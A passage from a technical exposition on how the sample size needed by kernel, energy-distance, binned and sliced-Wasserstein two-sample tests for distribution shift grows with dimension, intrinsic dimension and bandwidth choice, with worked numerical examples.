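A shift is undetectable when its contribution is much smaller than the noise. Setting the largest possible contribution equal to 1/(n√d) gives the growth rate that the total number of inputs, 2n, must at least match:

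| P and Q first differ in | Largest MMD² | Total inputs must grow at least as fast as | Value at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means or total variance | order 1 | no minimum | none |
| Covariances, with equal total variance | order 1/d | √d | 28 |
| Third or fourth moments | order 1/d² | d^1.5 | 21,000 |
| Fifth or sixth moments | order 1/d⁴ | d^3.5 | 13 billion |

Yan and Zhang's general rule is that if the total number of inputs grows more slowly than d^(2r−5/2), for r ≥ 2, the test can detect differences only in the first 2(r − 1) moments. The first row has no minimum because it allows mean shifts whose squared length grows in proportion to d. For a shift of fixed length, the constant term is of order Ψ²/d, and the square-root law still applies.

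### What the thresholds mean in practice

The values in the last column aren't sample sizes. They show how the requirement grows, without the constant in front, and the constant can be large. Suppose P has 768 independent standard Gaussian features. Under Q, the features form 384 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 inside each pair, and nothing else changes. For equal samples, equal means and equal total variances, Yan and Zhang's power formula for a Gaussian kernel is

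Φ( −z + n‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² / (γ²√(2·tr((Σ_P + Σ_Q)²))) )

Here ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is 192, tr((Σ_P + Σ_Q)²) is 3,264 and γ² is 1,536, so the formula gives 80% power at about 1,600 inputs per sample. The proof requires the total number of inputs to grow more slowly than d, but for this shift the terms it drops change the answer by less than 1%.

The required n grows as √d, as the table shows, but the total of 3,200 inputs is more than a hundred times √768. With a total of only 28 inputs (about √768), or 14 per sample, the test's alarm rate is barely above 5%.

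An engineer who knew which features were paired could tell P from Q with only one input, by multiplying the two features in each pair and averaging the 384 products. This average has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 under P, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.06 under Q. The kernel test needs far more data because it compares inputs only by the distance between them, and pairwise correlations hardly affect the distribution of distances.

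Yan and Zhang checked the theory in simulations with 1,000 repetitions each. For a mean shift and a covariance shift at 800 features, observed power followed the formula as n rose from 28 to about 570. To test the third-moment threshold, they used 50 features and compared Gaussian with Poisson variables of the same mean and variance. Power stayed close to the false-alarm rate while n was much smaller than 50^1.5, or about 354. By the same expansion, reaching 80% power in this example takes roughly 6,000 inputs per sample.

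The thresholds assume that each input is a linear combination of independent variables and that no direction has a variance that grows with d. Many real inputs violate these assumptions. The second holds when features are correlated only with their near neighbours, but fails when all features share a common correlation. In photographs, overall brightness changes nearly every pixel together, so the thresholds may not hold for raw pixels. Strong correlation can also make a change easier to detect. If Q gives every pair of features a correlation of 0.5, the sum of squared differences grows as d² instead of d, and the curvature term no longer shrinks with dimension.

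### Distributions with the same marginals

A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution when all other features are ignored. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves that permutation tests based on MMD or the energy distance are inconsistent as d grows if each feature has the same marginal distribution under P and Q. The proof covers both a fixed n and an n that grows slowly with d. When n grows and features depend only on near neighbours, the proof requires n to grow more slowly than √d, which agrees with the threshold for covariances.

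Kernel tests are consistent at a fixed dimension, meaning that their power tends to one as the sample grows. Zhu and Shao's result doesn't contradict this, because they let the dimension grow faster than the sample size, and the power then does not tend to one.

Two examples use fair coin flips as features. Under P, all the flips are independent. In the first example, the features under Q come in pairs, and the second feature in each pair is an exact copy of the first. In the second, they come in triples, and the third feature records whether the first two agree. Any two features in a triple are still independent, so every pairwise distribution is the same under P and Q. The theory predicts a large loss of power for the copies and no power beyond the false-alarm rate for the triples. Simulations with samples of 70 and 30 matched these predictions for MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels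 and for the energy distance.

At 768 features, detecting the copies takes about 440 inputs per sample, according to the power formula. With 50 per sample, the test detects them in only 9% of runs. The triples first appear in the third-order term, and detecting them takes about 450,000 inputs per sample. Yet a single input from Q satisfies the rule in all 256 triples, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

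Even a change in total variance, which does affect the constant term, can take many inputs to detect. If the variance of each of 768 independent features rises by 10%, MMD with the median heuristic needs about 110 inputs per sample, while comparing the average squared length of the inputs takes about four if the noise level is known. Zhu and Shao simulated a similar case, raising the standard deviation of some or all of 500 features by 5%. The kernel and energy tests had very little power with samples of 70 and 30, but two other distance-based tests, one by Li and one by Biswas and Ghosh, detected the change well.

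### Adding up distances feature by feature

Zhu and Shao recommend replacing the Euclidean distance in the energy distance with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The energy distance between P and Q then equals the sum of the energy distances between their marginals. Because the L1 distance applies no nonlinear function to the sum over features, concentration doesn't reduce the effect of a change in the shape of any marginal, which adds its full energy distance to the total.

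In the simulations, some Gaussian features were replaced by values of −1 or 1 with equal probability, or by uniform variables with the same mean and variance. Only the L1 test gained power as more features changed. But the L1 energy distance is exactly zero whenever P and Q have the same marginals, so the test cannot detect any other difference between them.

The next table gives the approximate number of inputs per sample that each of the two approaches needs for 80% power at 768 features, using the median heuristic for MMD. In every row, the shift leaves each feature's mean and variance unchanged.

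| Change from P to Q | Gaussian-kernel MMD | L1 energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 within pairs | 1,600 | never reliable |
| Every second feature copies the one before | 440 | never reliable |
| Every third feature records whether two others agree | 450,000 | never reliable |
| Gaussian features become coin flips | 2.4 million | 4 |

The 4 in the last row is the smallest sample size at which a permutation test can detect a shift at the 5% level. Per-feature Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests would also detect that change but would need more data, because they rely on the most extreme feature instead of combining evidence across features.

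To detect a weak mean shift in independent Gaussian features, the L1 test needs only about 12% more inputs than the Chen-Qin test or MMD.

Zhu and Shao also compared the tests on three sets of recorded curves with 10 to 60 curves per class. All the tests had high power in separating strawberry purees from other purees by their spectra. The L1 test did best on the electricity use of kitchen appliances and on earthquake records. The classes in these datasets do differ, but nobody knows in which moments. The results therefore show that the L1 test can help, but not how often it does.

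Zhu and Shao argue that marginal differences are like main effects in an experiment, which statisticians usually test before interactions. This is sound advice with a few dozen inputs per sample, since a kernel test has almost no power against interactions at that size. It is less convincing for a monitor with thousands of inputs, where a Gaussian kernel can detect moderate correlations spread over many features and the L1 test still can't.

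### How the bandwidth changes the power

The bandwidth hardly matters for mean shifts once it is large enough, but it matters a great deal for covariance shifts. The power formula for covariance shifts has γ² in the denominator, so a smaller bandwidth raises the power. This is because a narrow kernel curves more over the range of distances that occur, and only the curvature responds to covariances.

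The table shows the effect for independent Gaussian features at d = 768. It lists the approximate number of inputs per sample needed for 80% power, calculated from the kernel's exact moments.

| Bandwidth γ | Mean shift, Ψ = 1 | Correlation of 0.5 within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the median heuristic | 200 | 6,400 |
| Median heuristic | 200 | 1,600 |
| Half | 210 | 410 |
| A quarter | 260 | 130 |

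The median heuristic is therefore a good choice for mean shifts, as Reddi and colleagues found, but a poor one for covariance shifts. Using a quarter of that bandwidth cuts the number of samples needed for the paired features by a factor of 12 and increases the number needed for the mean shift by only 30%.

Yan and Zhang found the same pattern in simulations. With 800 features, whose correlation halved with each step between them, power rose as the squared bandwidth fell from 2d to 0.5d. At a squared bandwidth of d, the Gaussian kernel had the highest power, followed by the Laplace kernel, the rational quadratic kernel and the energy distance. Their formula implies that the energy distance needs four times as many inputs as the Gaussian kernel in that setting, and twice as many as a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic. The energy distance has no useful bandwidth to adjust, because rescaling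 it changes the signal and the noise by the same factor.

Their result that smaller bandwidths are better applies only while γ² stays in proportion to d. With a bandwidth an eighth of the median heuristic, a typical pair of inputs at d = 768 has a similarity of exp(−64). A pair whose squared distance is two standard deviations below average counts about 700 times as much, so a few unusually close pairs determine the result. *A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when γ² grows more slowly than √d, the variance of a single term in the statistic grows exponentially relative to the part that depends on only one input. Much smaller bandwidths can work better for data near a low-dimensional surface, because distances along the surface vary more.

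An engineer who doesn't know what will change can run the test at several bandwidths and divide the false-alarm rate among them. If the three bandwidths are the median heuristic, half of it and a quarter of it, each test runs at a level of 1.67%. Detecting the mean shift then takes at most about 240 inputs per sample instead of 203, and detecting the paired features takes about 160 instead of 1,600. The engineer can go further and learn the kernel's shape from part of the data.

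### Thresholds and power calculations without shuffling

The distribution of the MMD estimate also changes with dimension. At a fixed dimension and with no shift, the estimate is distributed as a weighted sum of chi-square variables. The weights depend on the unknown P, which is one reason for using permutations. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, show that a simpler threshold works when n and d are both large. They divide the MMD estimate by an estimate of its standard deviation under the null, computed from the pooled samples. With no shift, this ratio is approximately standard normal, and the test reports a shift when it exceeds 1.645.

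Gao and Shao's result covers Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the energy distance, and it does not require the inputs to be linear combinations of independent variables. The main condition is again that no small set of directions dominates the variance. When this holds, the normal approximation can improve as the dimension rises, because the weighted sum has many terms of similar size.

Yan and Zhang derive the same normal limit under their narrower model, but estimate the standard deviation differently. In their simulations, the normal approximation was accurate with 32 inputs per sample and 1,000 features, with 200 inputs and 200 features, and with 1,000 inputs and 100 features.

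For a given n and d, the guarantee on the false-alarm rate is much weaker than the accuracy seen in simulations. For independent features, Gao and Shao's bound on the error in that rate is a constant times (1/(2n) + 1/d)^(1/5). With 500 inputs per sample and 768 features, this is already 0.30 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound can't guarantee a 5% level. A permutation threshold is exact at any n and d.

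Gao and Shao argue for the normal threshold because it is faster than shuffling, but they count the full computation of the statistic again for every shuffle. The normal threshold saves less time if the engineer stores the matrix of similarities, because shuffling changes only the labels and the program never has to recompute a distance between two 768-dimensional vectors.

Gao and Shao also prove that their test can detect higher-order differences when the sample is large relative to the dimension. Yan and Zhang point out that this result requires the total sample to grow faster than d³ for differences in third moments, and d³ is about 450 million at d = 768. In their own expansion, the boundary is d^1.5. The gap probably comes from the method of proof, since the larger rate is sufficient for detection but has not been shown to be necessary.

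Calculating a test's power requires the distribution of the MMD estimate under a shift, and Huang and colleagues correct a standard formula for it. In classical theory, the estimate is approximately normal when P and Q differ, and its variance comes from how much a single input moves the statistic, which shrinks as 1/n. A second source of variance comes from pairs of inputs and shrinks as 1/n². It soon becomes negligible at a fixed dimension but can be the larger of the two in high dimensions. Huang and colleagues show that the limiting distribution depends on the ratio of the standard deviation of a single term in the statistic to the standard deviation of that term's average given one input. The classical normal limit holds if this ratio is small compared with √n. If the ratio is large compared with √n, the limit is a weighted sum of chi-square variables, which has a larger variance and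 may be asymmetric.

For a Gaussian mean shift of fixed length and a squared bandwidth proportional to d, the ratio grows as √d. The change therefore happens when n is comparable to d. The earlier example, with 768 features, Ψ = 1 and 203 inputs per sample, is well on the high-dimensional side. The Chen-Qin statistic has a standard deviation of 0.434 in that example, but the classical formula gives only 0.199. With a threshold of 0.635 and a mean of 1, the classical formula therefore predicts 97% power instead of 80%.

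The test statistic isn't guaranteed to be nearly normal under a shift either. With a linear kernel, 50 inputs and 1,000 features, Huang and colleagues got a visibly asymmetric distribution that matched a shifted and rescaled chi-square. An engineer who can simulate the shift of interest avoids both problems by drawing repeated samples and counting alarms.

### What cheaper statistics cost

The linear-time version of MMD splits the inputs into groups of four, two from the reference sample and two from the window. It computes an MMD estimate from each group and averages the estimates.

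Each group's estimate has the right average but is noisy. For a linear kernel with σ = 1, its standard deviation is about √(4d), or 55 at d = 768, while a shift of Ψ = 0.5 raises its average by only 0.25. Averaging n/2 independent groups reduces the noise by a factor of √(n/2). The full estimate reuses each input in many pairs, and for a weak shift the errors of different pairs are uncorrelated, so its noise falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

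The linear-time test therefore needs about the square of the number of inputs that the full test needs. For a mean shift, this gives the figure of 49.5·d/Ψ⁴, or about 608,000 inputs per sample at d = 768 and Ψ = 0.5, compared with 813 for the full test. The same rule applies to other weak shifts. For the paired features with a correlation of 0.5, the full test needs 1,600 inputs and the linear-time test needs about 2.6 million.

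At equal power, the linear-time test saves little computation. In the mean-shift example, it evaluates the kernel about 1.2 million times, compared with about 1.3 million for the full test. It does use less memory, because it can process each group and then discard it. It suits a service with almost unlimited traffic and no need for a quick alarm.

With ten blocks, the block version needs about 2,500 inputs per sample in the same example. There is little reason to use either shortcut when a monitor gathers only a few thousand inputs per window, because fully comparing two samples of 2,500 inputs takes about 12.5 million kernel evaluations, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

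## Worst-case sample sizes and the role of intrinsic dimension

The sample sizes so far are each for a known kind of shift, such as a change in means or in correlations. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect might want a sample size at which one test detects every shift above some minimum size. With 20 features, that sample size can reach trillions. It depends on the distance used to measure the shift, on how finely the two distributions may vary, and on whether the inputs vary in all 20 dimensions or lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

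### An empty region in the middle of the data

Suppose each input has d features between 0 and 1, and P is uniform over the resulting cube. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider a smaller cube in the middle, for example the one where every feature lies between 1/4 and 3/4. It covers half the range of each feature but only 2^(−d) of the volume. With 1,000 inputs in each of the two samples, the chance that all 2,000 miss the inner cube is 14% at d = 10 and 99.8% at d = 20.

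If Q differs from P only inside the inner cube, a sample with no inputs there cannot help distinguish the two. At d = 20, any 5% test therefore has power of at most 5.2%, however much the two densities differ inside the cube.

In this example, only about one input in a million comes from the inner cube at d = 20, so a shift confined to it would hardly affect a deployed model. The minimax result of Arias-Castro and colleagues is more serious because it applies to differences that spread over the whole cube.

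### The minimax rate

The minimax rate is the smallest difference, as a function of sample size, that some test can detect for every alternative in a stated class. Arias-Castro and colleagues measure the difference by the L2 distance, the square root of the integral of (p − q)², where p and q are the densities of P and Q. Their class contains densities of smoothness s, where s = 1 bounds the slope of the density and s = 2 bounds how fast the slope can change.

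With n inputs in the smaller sample, they prove that no test works reliably in the worst case below an L2 distance of order

n^(−2s/(4s+d))

Solving for n, the sample size needed at a given distance is of order

distance^(−2−d/(2s))

For s = 1 and a distance of 0.1, this gives 1,000 inputs at d = 2, ten million at d = 10 and a trillion at d = 20. These figures ignore the theorem's constant factor, which is unspecified and depends on d. Statisticians call such exponential growth the "curse of dimensionality". The required n also grows much faster as shifts get smaller. Halving a mean shift multiplies n by 4, but halving the L2 distance multiplies it by 4,096 at d = 20 and s = 1.

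The proof divides the cube into a grid of small boxes and puts a ripple in each, so that the density of Q is slightly too high in one part of the box and slightly too low in another. A coin toss for each box decides which part is which, so there are a huge number of candidates for Q. A tester who doesn't know the tosses has to search over all the boxes. The smoothness limit determines how small the boxes can be. At s = 1, a ripple of height 0.1 fits into boxes about a tenth of a unit wide, so there are about 10^d boxes.

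The bound holds even when P is known exactly, since the proof starts from that easier problem. A larger reference sample therefore can't remove the curse of dimensionality.

Older papers often reported that general tests detect differences of order 1/√n in any dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that these results assume the form of the difference is fixed in advance and only its size shrinks as n grows. They find this assumption hard to justify when both distributions are unknown. The older view has some merit for monitoring, because a new camera changes pictures in the same way however many the engineer collects. But the constant in the 1/√n result depends on the form of the shift and has no upper limit, so the result can't provide a sample size for an unknown shift.

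*Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (Kim, 2026) gives the same rate when the difference between P and Q is measured by the L1 distance, the integral of |p − q|. This distance is easier to interpret, because an L1 distance of 0.1 means that the probability of some set of inputs differs by five percentage points between P and Q.

### The binned chi-squared test

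A simple test attains the minimax rate. It divides each axis into κ equal intervals, which makes K = κ^d boxes, and counts the reference inputs (M) and window inputs (N) in each box. When the two samples are the same size, the statistic is the sum of (M − N)² over all boxes. Arias-Castro and colleagues set κ to n^(2/(4s+d)), rounded down, and recommend setting the threshold by permutation.

At d = 2 and n = 1,000, this rule gives 10 intervals per axis, and each box holds an average of 10 inputs from each sample. At d = 10 and n = ten million, it also gives 10 intervals per axis, but each sample has an average of only one input per thousand boxes. The test still works because it counts pairs of inputs that share a box. Apart from a constant, the statistic is the number of ordered pairs from the same sample that share a box, minus twice the number of pairs from different samples that do. This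 is an MMD whose kernel is 1 for inputs in the same box and 0 otherwise. In both examples, chance alone produces about 5,000 unordered pairs that share a box within each sample.

The test's power also follows the square-root law for mean shifts, with the number of boxes, K, in place of the number of features. Suppose P gives every box the same probability, and Q gives half of them 10% more and the other half 10% less. The L2 distance is then 0.1, and the paper's variance formula implies that 80% power requires about 7.03√K/0.1² inputs per sample. The curse of dimensionality arises because K grows exponentially with d.

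The next table compares the rate with this calculation, which includes the constants. When there are few boxes, the calculation uses the chi-square distribution instead of the square-root formula.

| Inputs per sample at L2 distance 0.1 | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for s = 1, no constants | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| Rate for s = 2, no constants | 320 | 32,000 | 10 million |
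| Binned test, 10 intervals per axis | 8,000 | 70 million | 7 trillion |
| Binned test, 4 intervals per axis | 3,800 | 720,000 | 740 million |
| Binned test, 2 intervals per axis | 2,200 | 23,000 | 720,000 |

The required number of samples depends heavily on the constants. At d = 20, going from ten intervals per axis to four cuts it almost ten-thousandfold, and a modest change in the slope limit can have that effect. The rate therefore shows how quickly the problem gets harder, but an engineer can't use it to determine how many pictures to collect.

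The rule for κ also fails in very high dimensions. At s = 1 and d = 768, it doesn't divide any axis until n reaches about 10^116. Below that sample size there is only one box, so both counts always equal n and the test can never report a shift.

The binned test needs s to choose κ, but an engineer rarely knows s. Arias-Castro and colleagues run the test with 2, 4, 8 and more intervals per axis and correct for the repeated testing, which raises the smallest detectable distance by a factor of order √(log n). Kim reduces this factor to an iterated logarithm and proves that no test can avoid it without knowing s. The effect is like dividing the sample size by √(log log n), which is about 1.5 at n = 10,000.

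Other tests attain the same rate, including some permutation and kernel tests. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) introduces one of the newest, which builds a random path that turns one sample into the other and checks whether the path looks the same in reverse. The proof requires the smoothness s to exceed 3d/4, which is 15 for 20 features. The exponent 2 + d/(2s) is then below 2.67, so the theorem applies only where smoothness has already removed most of the curse of dimensionality.

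### Distances that shrink with dimension

Under some theorems, a test can detect a shift of order 1/√n in any dimension, where the shift is measured in MMD or a related distance. This is consistent with the minimax rate because these distances can themselves shrink as the dimension grows.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth shows how this happens. The kernel smooths the two densities before comparing them, which nearly erases rapid oscillations. Suppose the only feature is an angle, uniform under P, and the density of Q oscillates by a fixed amount either once or four times per full turn. The L2 distance between P and Q is the same in both cases. With a bandwidth of a quarter turn, however, MMD² is about 10,000 times smaller for the faster oscillation, so the test needs about 10,000 times as many inputs to detect it.

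*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) summarises the theory. With n samples, the MMD test detects any difference whose MMD is of order 1/√n, and no test can improve on that rate. But with a fixed kernel, the test is optimal only when the shift is measured by that kernel's MMD, and it does not attain the minimax rate for L2 distance.

For a mean shift under the median heuristic, MMD² shrinks roughly as Ψ²/d, so the seemingly dimension-free guarantee requires n of order d/Ψ². The test needs only n of order √d/Ψ², because a mean shift is easier to detect than the worst alternative with the same MMD.

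The sliced Wasserstein distance works similarly. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Computing it is slow in high dimensions but fast in one dimension, where it only requires sorting the two samples. The sliced version projects all inputs onto random directions, computes the distance along each direction and averages the results.

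Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine this statistic with a permutation threshold. They prove that the test has the required power if

SW_p^p ≥ C/√(min(L, n))

where L is the number of random directions and p is the power to which the formula raises distances. They also prove that no test can improve on 1/√n. For p = 1 the bound applies to the distance itself, but for p = 2 it applies to the squared distance, so the detectable distance shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

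The constant C doesn't contain d explicitly, but dimension affects the condition in two ways:

- The sliced distance shrinks. Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, gives exact formulas for distributions that differ only by a translation. In that case the Wasserstein distance equals the length of the translation, but a random direction captures only a fraction of it, on average about √(2/(πd)). That is 10% at d = 60 and 2.9% at d = 768.
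- C depends on the radius of a ball that contains all the data, and it has to grow with that radius because rescaling the inputs rescales the distance. An input with 768 standardised features has a typical length of about 28, so the radius must be at least that large.

Together, these effects turn the guarantee for p = 1 into a requirement of order d²/Ψ² for a mean shift.

For other differences the sliced distance can shrink much faster. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) proves that the sliced distance becomes exponentially coarser than the Wasserstein distance as the dimension grows. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a sharp exponent of 1/d for the comparison at p = 1, so two distributions in a ball of fixed size can have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 and a sliced distance of order 0.1^d. At d = 10, detecting a sliced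 distance of 10^(−10) at the 1/√n rate would take about 10^20 inputs.

The sliced test can still be a reasonable choice. In Tran and Schreuder's experiments, it was competitive with Gaussian and Laplace MMD when two of 60 features became more variable. It did much better than Gaussian MMD at telling a five-dimensional ball from its surface, although Laplace MMD did even better. In a mean-shift experiment with Gaussian data, however, it had less power than MMD with any of the three kernels they tried. Using more directions helped but required more computation.

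### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The minimax rate assumes that the data can fill all d dimensions, but real inputs often lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The dimension of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension, written d₀ here. For example, if a camera photographs one object on a turntable, every picture has thousands of pixels but depends on a single angle, so the pictures lie on a curve and d₀ = 1.

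On such a surface, two inputs fall within a small distance r of each other with probability of order r^(d₀), rather than r^d. Close pairs, which both binned and kernel tests depend on, are therefore much more common than they would be if the inputs filled all d dimensions.

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the binned test keeps its minimax rate on a surface, with d₀ in place of d. The engineer doesn't need to know where the surface lies, because boxes that miss it stay empty and contribute nothing. But the best box width depends on d₀, so an engineer who doesn't know d₀ again has to try several widths. Similarly, *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) shows that when tests for a difference near one chosen point use nearest-neighbour or kernel regression, their performance depends only on d₀.

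Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove a corresponding theorem for kernel tests such as MMD. Their densities have smoothness β, which can be at most 2 for the purposes of the theorem. The test is powerful if the squared L2 distance is at least of order

n^(−2β/(d₀+4β))

and the bandwidth γ shrinks as n^(−1/(d₀+4β)). The number of coordinates in each input appears nowhere in the rate.

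The bandwidth γ has to be small enough to resolve the differences between P and Q, because a wide kernel blurs them. But γ^(d₀)·n has to stay large, because few pairs of inputs are close enough to count under a narrow kernel. The median heuristic doesn't account for the first requirement. It bases γ on the median distance between inputs, which settles at a fixed value as n grows, so the kernel never becomes narrow enough to resolve finer differences.

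The theorem gives only the rate at which the bandwidth γ shrinks, and that rate can be slow. With d₀ = 20 and β = 2, going from a thousand inputs to a million reduces γ by only 22%. Cheng and Xie therefore advise engineers to search among bandwidths below the median distance instead of calculating one from the formula.

Their rate has the same form as the minimax rate, n^(−2β/(d₀+4β)), but applies to the squared distance. For the distance itself it becomes n^(−β/(d₀+4β)), so the theorem requires the square of the minimax sample size. At β = 1 and a distance of 0.1, that means 10^6 inputs instead of 10^3 for d₀ = 2, and 10^14 instead of 10^7 for d₀ = 10, again ignoring constants.

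The gap probably comes from Cheng and Xie's proof, which bounds the noise in the full statistic by the noise in its linear-time version. The linear-time version needs about the square of the full test's sample size. They note that the full Gaussian-kernel test attains the minimax rate when the data fill an ordinary d₀-dimensional space, and suggest that the same may hold on surfaces. The result for the binned test supports this by showing that the faster rate is achievable on surfaces. The binned test's boxes also shrink as n^(−2/(d₀+4s)), with twice the exponent of Cheng and Xie's bandwidth, so a sharper theorem might require narrower kernels.

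Both theorems assume that P and Q lie on the same surface. A blurred lens or a new file format may move pictures to a different surface, a case that Arias-Castro and colleagues don't address. Such a shift can be easy to detect when the two surfaces are several bandwidths apart, because pairs from different samples then have almost no similarity while pairs within a sample still have some, which makes MMD large. Detection is harder when the gap between the surfaces is narrower than the bandwidth.

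### Rotated digits at rising resolution

Cheng and Xie tested the theory on images that lie along a curve. They rotated a handwritten 8 by random angles between 0 and 90 degrees, with one distribution of angles for the reference sample and another for the window. They then raised the resolution from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 pixels, which increased the number of coordinates from 100 to 1,600 while the intrinsic dimension stayed at one. Each power estimate used 500 runs.

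Power stayed roughly constant as the resolution rose, at all five bandwidths tested. The best bandwidth was 20 grey levels per pixel, which did better than the bandwidth of about 70 given by the median heuristic.

This is consistent with the square-root law, which applies when each new feature adds independent noise. The extra pixels in a sharper picture mostly repeat their neighbours. Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore roughly quadruples both the squared difference between the mean images and the noise √(8·tr(Σ²))/n in the Chen-Qin statistic, so even a test of means would keep its power.

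A second experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits, whose underlying surface is unknown. The window contained about 6,000 images, of which 2.5% came from a tight cluster of similar 1s. A bandwidth of 25 grey levels per pixel separated the observed statistic from the null distribution more clearly than the median heuristic's bandwidth of 93. The comparison used a single pair of samples, so it illustrates the benefit of a narrow kernel but doesn't measure power. The shift was also very local, which favours narrow kernels.

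### The intrinsic dimension of real inputs

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) applied a maximum-likelihood version of this method to MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets, and found dimensions far below the number of pixels. The table uses ranges that *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes for such estimates. The last column is computed from the minimax rate for s = 2 at an L2 distance of 0.1, ignoring constants.

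| Collection | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Worst-case inputs per sample |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 5,600 to 180,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 180,000 to 320 million |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 320 million to 5.6 trillion |

For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, the same formula gives a worst-case sample size of 10^770 pictures. Using an intrinsic dimension of 26 instead reduces this to hundreds of millions, which is still impractical.

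Rabanser and colleagues detected many of their simulated shifts with far fewer images than the worst case requires. Those shifts change images broadly, whereas the worst case consists of fine ripples in an unknown pattern. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore only part of the reason tests work on images.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are uncertain. For the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* reports values from about 16 to 34, depending on the variant of its method, and notes that newer estimators based on diffusion models give much larger values than older ones. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a result that the chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially with the sample size when the data lie on a single well-behaved surface.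 The disagreement between estimates suggests that real pictures don't meet this condition. They may lie on several surfaces of different dimensions, or only near one.

There is less evidence on text embeddings. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models write variations of medical texts from the PubMed database and embedded them as 768-dimensional vectors. The estimated intrinsic dimension was between 10 and 21 for variations from one model and between 4 and 32 for another, and it changed with how randomly the model wrote. Each estimate covers variations of a single text, but a monitor receives texts on many subjects, so the dimension of its traffic could be higher.

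*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that, for some models, the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings also depends on the task described in the prompt. An engineer who changes the prompt therefore has to re-embed the reference sample and may need a different bandwidth.

### When noise fills the remaining dimensions

Sensor noise moves images off any low-dimensional surface. Cheng and Xie extend their theorem to inputs with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, provided σ is below a constant times γ/√d. The noise vector has length about σ√d, so this condition limits it to roughly the bandwidth γ. For 768-dimensional embeddings and a bandwidth of 0.3, σ must be below about 0.011 times the constant.

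The theorem also requires γ to shrink as n grows, so any fixed amount of noise eventually violates the condition. Suppose d₀ = 10, β = 2, and the noise vector is half as long as the typical distance across the surface. Ignoring constants, the guarantee then holds only up to about 260,000 inputs. With more inputs, the prescribed bandwidth is shorter than the noise vector, and the data no longer look low-dimensional at that scale.

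The full test can probably tolerate more noise than the theorem allows. If both samples have equal noise, the noise adds 2dσ² on average to the squared distance between two inputs, with a standard deviation of √(8d)σ². This average increase multiplies every similarity by the same factor, which doesn't affect a permutation test. Only the variation around the average weakens the test, and it stays below γ² when σ is below roughly γ/d^(1/4). At d = 768, this limit is about five times γ/√d.

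Cheng and Xie's experiment fits this calculation. They added noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels to the rotated digits. Power hardly changed at bandwidths of 10 grey levels per pixel and above. At a bandwidth of 5, power fell below the median heuristic's, and the loss was greater at low resolution. The theorem's condition doesn't explain that difference, because the ratio of σ√d to γ is the same at every resolution. By the calculation above, the noise should cut the test's signal-to-noise ratio to about 22% of its clean value at 100 pixels, but only to 86% at 1,600.

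Cheng and Xie give no rate for stronger noise. A wider kernel satisfies the noise condition but blurs fine differences along the surface. If the noise dominates the distances between inputs, the kernel test again compares little more than means. An engineer who knew the surface could discard the noise perpendicular to it, which for d₀ = 20 and d = 768 would shorten the noise vector from about 28σ to 4.5σ. In practice the surface is unknown, so the engineer has to approximate it with learned low-dimensional features.

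## Reducing the dimension before testing

An engineer can compress each picture from 3,072 numbers to a few dozen before testing for shift. Compression removes noise but can also remove the shift, so it reduces the required sample size only if it removes proportionately more noise than shift.

Compression cannot make two distributions more different. If a map φ turns each input x into a shorter vector φ(x), any test on the compressed samples is also a test on the original inputs, because we can apply φ first and then run the test. The best possible test on the original inputs is therefore at least as powerful as any test on the compressed samples. Compression can still help in practice because the best possible test is unknown, and the available ones lose power as noise accumulates over thousands of features.

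### The break-even rule

For a weak mean shift in uncorrelated features of equal variance, the Chen-Qin test needs about 7.03√d/Ψ² inputs per sample. Suppose the engineer projects the inputs onto k perpendicular directions, and the projection retains a share r of Ψ². The noise in each remaining direction is unchanged, so the test now needs about 7.03√k/(rΨ²) inputs. This is fewer than before if

r > √(k/d)

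| Dimensions kept | Break-even share from d = 768 | Break-even share from d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 6% |
| 32 | 20% | 10% |
| 128 | 41% | 20% |
| 768 | no reduction | 50% |

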